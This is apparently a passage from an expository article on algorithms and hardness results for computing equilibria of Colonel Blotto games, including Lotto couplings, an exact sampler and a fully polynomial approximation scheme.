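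With r products there are r numbers to guess. Trying 100 values for each means solving 100^r linear programs, which is manageable for a small fixed r even if the players have trillions of allocations. Pollatos and Kontogiannis use a more refined method, from a theorem Stephen Vavasis published in 1992 about minimising quadratic functions of low rank. For a fixed rank, the method approximates the minimum to within any chosen fraction ε of the difference between the function's largest and smallest values, in time polynomial in the problem size and 1/ε.

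Their program represents strategies as flows through the layered graph and uses the same best-response inequalities as the linear program of Behnezhad and colleagues. It also caps w₁ + w₂ at the largest possible combined payoff, which a dynamic program finds in about n⁴k steps. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the gap then lies between 0 and 2. A solution whose error is at most a fraction ε/2 of that range has a gap of at most ε, so neither player can gain more than ε by changing strategy.

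For every fixed r, the total time is polynomial in the budgets, k and 1/ε, though the exponent may grow with r. The paper gives no explicit exponents and reports no experiments. *Bilinear Games* (Garg, Jiang and Mehta, 2011) already gave an approximation scheme for a wider class of games, which includes Blotto written in terms of flows. But both the rank it uses and the error it can guarantee depend on how the game is written down.

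An efficient exact algorithm for every fixed rank is unlikely. Mehta (2014), in *Constant Rank Bimatrix Games are PPAD-hard*, proved that finding an exact equilibrium is PPAD-hard for payoff tables of rank 3 or more. A Blotto game with two battlefields and arbitrary payoffs can represent any such table, so finding an exact equilibrium of these Blotto games is also PPAD-hard.

The algorithm covers only games of low rank. With three or more battlefields, the rank is the sum of the individual battlefields' contributions, minus at most 2 because of the budgets. A low rank therefore means that the players' interests are strictly opposed on all but a few battlefields, apart from terms that depend on one player alone.

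### Different values for the same battlefield

Pollatos and Kontogiannis leave open the case of ordinary winner-takes-all Blotto in which two players value the battlefields differently, and neither result settles it. Their hardness proofs don't apply because they use payoffs that reward a player even on battlefields where the opponent has sent far more soldiers. The fixed-rank algorithm doesn't help either, because with a hundred soldiers each and ten battlefields, a single battlefield that the players value differently is enough to raise the rank to 100.

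More is known when budgets are divisible. Bichler and Ghosh can compute an exact equilibrium for some of these games, using marginals from Kovenock and Roberson's work on General Lotto. Suppose both budgets are 1 and there are four battlefields. Player 1 values the first two at 0.3 each and the last two at 0.2 each, while player 2 values the first two at 0.2 each and the last two at 0.3 each. In equilibrium, each player sends an amount uniform on [0, 0.6] to each preferred battlefield. On each of the other two, the player sends nothing with probability 1/3 and otherwise draws an amount from the same uniform distribution.

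Against these marginals, a player earns at most 1/3 per unit of budget, plus 0.1 from each preferred battlefield because the opponent sometimes stays away. No allocation can therefore earn more than 0.2 + 1/3, or about 0.533, and both players earn this maximum. Each gets more than half of the battlefields' total value to them because each wins their preferred battlefields more often.

In general, the method must find two parameters that make both players' average spending match their budgets. It sorts the battlefields by the ratio of the players' values and solves an equation of degree at most three between each pair of neighbouring ratios, which takes about k log k operations. The marginals give an equilibrium if no range is longer than the smaller budget. If every candidate fails this test, the game may still have another kind of equilibrium, but Bichler and Ghosh have no general method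 for finding one.

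## 2026: an approximation scheme for budgets that can be divided without limit

Players can divide a budget of money or time as finely as they like, so each has infinitely many allocations. The solutions built by hand cover many of these games, but not all of those in which the players have different budgets and the battlefields have different values. In November 2026 Bichler and Ghosh gave an algorithm that approximates an equilibrium of any such two-player game, provided the players agree on what each battlefield is worth. Below, the larger budget is 1, the smaller is b, and the battlefield values add up to 1 unless stated otherwise.

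### Why a fine grid is not enough

An obvious approach is to cut both budgets into small equal units, treat the units as soldiers, and run an exact algorithm for the discrete game. Bichler and Ghosh use an example with two battlefields worth 1/2 each and budgets of 1 and 2/3 to show that smaller units may not give a better approximation.

This example divides the stronger player's budget into 30 units and the weaker player's into 20. The weaker player sends 0, 10 or 20 units to the first battlefield with equal probability, and the rest to the second. The stronger player uses the four allocations below. If both players are restricted to whole units, these strategies form an exact equilibrium in which the stronger player earns 2/3 and the weaker player earns 1/3. The last two columns show what the weaker player would earn from two deviations.

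| Stronger player's allocation | Probability | Payoff from (9, 11) | Payoff from (9.5, 10.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 21) | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| (11, 19) | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| (20, 10) | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (21, 9) | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average | | 1/3 | 5/12 |

To beat both a bid of 9 on the first battlefield and a bid of 10 on the second, the weaker player needs 10 + 11 = 21 in whole units, one more than the budget. With half units, 9.5 + 10.5 = 20 is enough, and the player gains 5/12 − 1/3 = 1/12 of the total value.

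A finer grid doesn't help. With 3,000 units against 2,000, the stronger player can use 999, 1,001, 2,000 and 2,001 on the first battlefield with the same probabilities. This is again an exact equilibrium on the grid, and the weaker player again gains 1/12 by sending 999.5. However small the units are, beating a bid on the grid takes a full extra unit, while any fraction of a unit is enough off the grid.

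The grid also has harmless equilibria. In the game with 30 units, the stronger player could choose (5, 25), (14, 16) or (23, 7) with equal probability. Every way of dividing 20 units, whole or not, loses both battlefields to at least one of these, so the weaker player can earn at most 1/3. But an algorithm for the discrete game could just as well return the other equilibrium. Bichler and Ghosh leave open whether some general rule for choosing or adjusting grid equilibria would work.

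### When the Lotto marginals fit together

Another approach starts from General Lotto, where players must meet their budgets only on average. When the players agree on the values, the equilibrium marginals are Roberson's, with each range scaled to the battlefield's value vᵢ. The stronger player's amount is uniform on [0, 2vᵢ], and the weaker player sends nothing with probability 1 − b and otherwise draws uniformly from the same range. If each player can couple these marginals so that the total never exceeds their budget, the result is a Blotto equilibrium in which the weaker player earns b/2.

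Perchet, Rigollet and Le Gouic (2022), in *An Algorithmic Solution to the Blotto Game using Multi-marginal Couplings*, proved that such couplings exist exactly when no battlefield is worth more than b/2. The condition is necessary for the same reason as in Roberson's solution, because the weaker player must sometimes send almost 2vᵢ to battlefield i. That nothing else is needed follows from work on joint mixability, which asks when random variables with given distributions can be coupled so that their total never varies. (Three fair coin flips, each worth 0 or 1, fail this test because their total averages 1.5 but is always a whole number.)

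The result does not need the groups of equally valuable battlefields that Schwartz and colleagues required. For ten equal battlefields, the condition is b ≥ 0.2, the boundary of the main case in Roberson's solution.

Perchet and colleagues also gave an algorithm for finding the couplings approximately. A table of joint probabilities for k battlefields would have a number of entries exponential in k, so they first reduce the problem to at most four random variables. They round these to a grid, then repeatedly rescale a table of joint probabilities until its marginals are nearly right. The rounding is safe here because the target marginals are spread evenly, apart from the chance of sending nothing. The time is of order

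k² + log(1/ε)/ε⁴,

whatever the budgets and values. (As printed in 2022, the final sampling step draws three of the variables independently, which would lose the link between them. Sampling from the totals of the finished table fixes this without changing the bound.)

### An exact sampler

Bichler and Ghosh replace the approximate table with explicit formulas. Their sampler draws from an exact equilibrium, and each draw takes time proportional to the number of battlefields.

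For example, suppose the budgets are 60 and 40 and the four battlefields are worth 1, 1, 2 and 2. The largest value is a third of the total, which is exactly b/2, so the condition holds. The older construction does not cover this game, because it needs at least three battlefields of each value.

The stronger player's amounts should be uniform on [0, 20], [0, 20], [0, 40] and [0, 40]. The sampler treats the first two battlefields as a group that receives an amount uniform on [0, 40] and splits it equally. That leaves three amounts, each uniform on [0, 40], which must add up to 60. With U uniform between 0 and 1, the player chooses with equal probability between

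(40U, 20 − 20U, 40 − 20U) and (40 − 40U, 20 + 20U, 20U).

The three amounts total 60 under both formulas. The first amount is uniform on [0, 40] under both, while each of the other two covers one half of that range under one formula and the remaining half under the other. If U = 1/4 and the player picks the first formula, the amounts are 10, 15 and 35, and the allocation is (5, 5, 15, 35).

The weaker player has the same ranges but contests each battlefield with probability only 2/3. The sampler first randomises these probabilities until at most one is strictly between 0 and 1. It starts by picking one of the two small battlefields with equal chance, then raises its probability to 1 and lowers the other's to 1/3. Each probability still averages 2/3, and expected spending stays at 40. After two more such steps, the probabilities might be 1, 0, 1 and 1/2.

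The player then abandons the second battlefield for this draw. The other three amounts must total 40, and the last must be zero half the time. The player chooses with equal probability between

(20U, 0, 20U, 40 − 40U) and (20 − 20U, 0, 20 + 20U, 0).

With U = 1/4, these are (5, 0, 5, 30) and (15, 0, 25, 0). Averaging over all the random choices, including those that set the probabilities, restores the original marginals.

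In general, grouping leaves at most three uniform amounts plus one that may be zero. When all four are present, the sampler usually splits them into two pairs and adds an auxiliary amount to each pair, Z to one and d − Z to the other, where d is a constant. It then couples the three amounts in each set so that their total is fixed. Because the auxiliary amounts add up to d, removing them leaves four amounts with a fixed total. For some ranges this construction is impossible, so the sampler first determines whether the fourth amount is zero and adjusts the distributions of the others to compensate.

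"Exact" here means exact on a computer that can store real numbers and draw them uniformly. With equal budgets and three equal battlefields, every equilibrium has continuous uniform marginals, so a program that outputs only fractions cannot sample from one exactly. Bichler and Ghosh also give a version for ordinary computers, which has an error of at most ε and runs in time polynomial in log(1/ε), so running time grows slowly as ε shrinks.

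### Does an equilibrium exist?

If one battlefield is worth more than b/2, the Lotto marginals cannot be used, and it is not obvious that an equilibrium exists. Nash's theorem guarantees one when armies are divided into whole soldiers, but it does not apply when there are infinitely many allocations and payoffs jump at ties. According to Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski, Roberson had already noted that the tie rule may need to change to ensure that an equilibrium exists.

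Under equal splitting, Boix-Adserà and colleagues relied on a theorem by Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin, and Perchet and colleagues relied on one by Philip Reny. Bichler and Ghosh show that the conditions of both theorems can fail in Blotto.

Their example has two battlefields worth 1/2 each and budgets of 1 and 1/3. If the stronger player chooses (1/3, 2/3) and the weaker chooses (1/3, 0), they tie on the first battlefield and earn 3/4 and 1/4. If the stronger player moves any tiny amount from the second battlefield to the first, both its bids exceed the weaker player's whole budget, so the payoffs become 1 and 0. They stay at 1 and 0 as the amount moved shrinks to zero. Reny's theorem requires that at least one player can secure more than its payoff in this limit, even if the opponent's strategy shifts slightly. The stronger player cannot earn more than 1, and the weaker cannot secure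 more than 0, so the condition fails.

This game does have an equilibrium, since the stronger player can send 1/2 to each battlefield and win everything. The example therefore shows a gap in the earlier arguments.

Bichler and Ghosh fill the gap with a direct proof that the best payoffs the two players can guarantee, or at least approach, add up to the total value. When b is below 1, the stronger player can make tiny random changes to its bids so that ties have probability zero. A tie at a positive amount then becomes a win about half the time, which is worth the same as sharing the battlefield, and a tie at zero becomes a win. The player loses almost no payoff, and payoffs vary continuously with the opponent's bids, so a standard minimax theorem applies. *Competition for a Majority* (Barelli, Govindan and Wilson, 2014) gives general conditions for games whose payoffs jump at ties, which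 offer another way to prove the same equality.

An ε-Nash equilibrium therefore exists for every positive ε. Proving that an exact equilibrium exists requires a further argument, because a player might be able to come arbitrarily close to the best guarantee without reaching it.

### Two finite sets

The general algorithm uses this equality to treat the players separately. For each player, it searches for a strategy that keeps the opponent's best payoff as low as possible. If both strategies are nearly optimal, together they form an approximate equilibrium.

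The search needs a finite set of bids. An unknown optimal strategy can be approximated with such a set by rounding each bid down to the nearest of the amounts that divide its battlefield's bid distribution into hundredths. Bids only fall, so every allocation stays within budget. The probability that a bid is at or below any given amount rises by at most one hundredth, so the opponent's best payoff rises by at most a hundredth of the total. Payoffs depend on how much probability moves past any amount, which this rounding limits directly, while an ordinary grid limits how far bids move.

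The rounded bids still depend on the unknown strategy, but their exact sizes don't matter as long as they keep the same order on each battlefield and every combination of them compares the same way with both budgets. Some set of fractions with bounded denominators satisfies all these comparisons. The algorithm can therefore use every fraction with a denominator up to that bound as a candidate bid, even though the strategy is unknown.

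The opponent only needs to consider bids that exactly match a candidate bid or barely exceed it. A combination of these bids is feasible if the matched or exceeded candidate bids add up to less than the budget, or exactly to the budget if the opponent only matches them. In the grid example, the bids of 9 and 10 add up to 19, so a player with 20 units can exceed both. Including one allocation for each feasible combination covers the infinitely many deviations.

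### Learning without listing either set

Both sets are far too large to list. The number of rounds multiplicative weights needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of options, but here it also has to satisfy the budget constraint exactly.

The algorithm keeps a separate distribution of bids for each side on each battlefield, without requiring these distributions to satisfy the budget. Multiplicative-weights updates shift them towards bids with higher payoffs. Because these updates alone could produce marginals that no valid strategy has, a dynamic program also picks one allocation within the budget for each side in every round. Penalties for differences between the distributions and the chosen allocations keep the two close, and further multiplicative-weights updates increase the penalties where the differences are largest.

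At the end, the algorithm discards the distributions and keeps the player's chosen allocations. The player's strategy is to pick one of these at random, so every draw is within budget.

The dynamic program resembles the one for best responses, but its table cannot have a row for every possible amount spent. The program instead rounds the allocations' scores and records the smallest budget that achieves each rounded score. It never rounds the budget, since even a tiny error could make a win that exceeds the budget appear to fit within it. The algorithm updates the distributions for long ranges of bids at once, rather than one bid at a time.

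Before learning starts, the algorithm shrinks games with many battlefields by replacing the least valuable battlefields with a limited number of equally valuable ones. It later divides the amounts assigned to the replacements among the original battlefields without exceeding the budget. With ε = 0.01, a game with a million battlefields shrinks to one with fewer than 2,304.

### What "fully polynomial" means

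If m is the smaller of k and 1/ε, computing the strategies takes about

k + m²/ε⁵

arithmetic operations, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. On an ordinary computer, where long numbers cost more, the bound is L + m³/ε⁶ bit operations, where L is the number of bits needed to write down the game and ε.

A polynomial-time approximation scheme finds a solution to within any chosen error ε, in time polynomial in the length of the input when ε is fixed. Its running time can still grow like k^(1/ε), which quickly becomes impractical as ε shrinks. A fully polynomial scheme must also run in time polynomial in 1/ε. Here, halving the error multiplies the main term of the first bound by 32 when there are few battlefields and by 128 when there are many. The running time depends on the budgets only through their number of digits, so the bound is not pseudo-polynomial.

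The constants make the algorithm impractical as written. For ten battlefields and ε = 0.1, the first formula gives about 10⁷ operations. But with the parameters in the paper's proof, the algorithm needs 2⁸² (about 5 × 10²⁴) rounds of learning and more than 2^150,000,000 candidate bids on each battlefield. Those parameters make the proof work for every game, and the paper reports no experiments showing how many rounds a typical game needs.

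Bichler and Ghosh state that ChatGPT helped optimise the scheme and improve its running-time bounds, including the nearly linear dependence on input length when ε is fixed. They also used it to work out proof details from their own sketches, draft parts of the paper, and write an implementation in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The Lean code includes formal proofs that the strategies respect the budgets and meet the equilibrium guarantees.

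### Beyond two players and common values

The general scheme works only for two players who agree on what each battlefield is worth. It computes their strategies separately, which is possible only when one player's gain is the other's loss.

For player-specific values, only the narrower coupling methods are available, and they work when the Lotto marginals fit within both budgets. The approximate algorithm of Perchet and colleagues also covers these games, but its main term grows with the fourth power of the largest ratio between the two players' values for the same battlefield. The exact sampler avoids this growth once it has found suitable marginals. Nobody has found a fully polynomial scheme for the remaining games with player-specific values, or for three players, even if all three have the same values.

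For two players with common values, Bichler and Ghosh leave open the main question of whether an algorithm polynomial in log(1/ε) exists for every game. When the coupling condition holds, an extra decimal digit of accuracy adds only a modest amount of work, but in the general scheme it multiplies the main term by at least 100,000.
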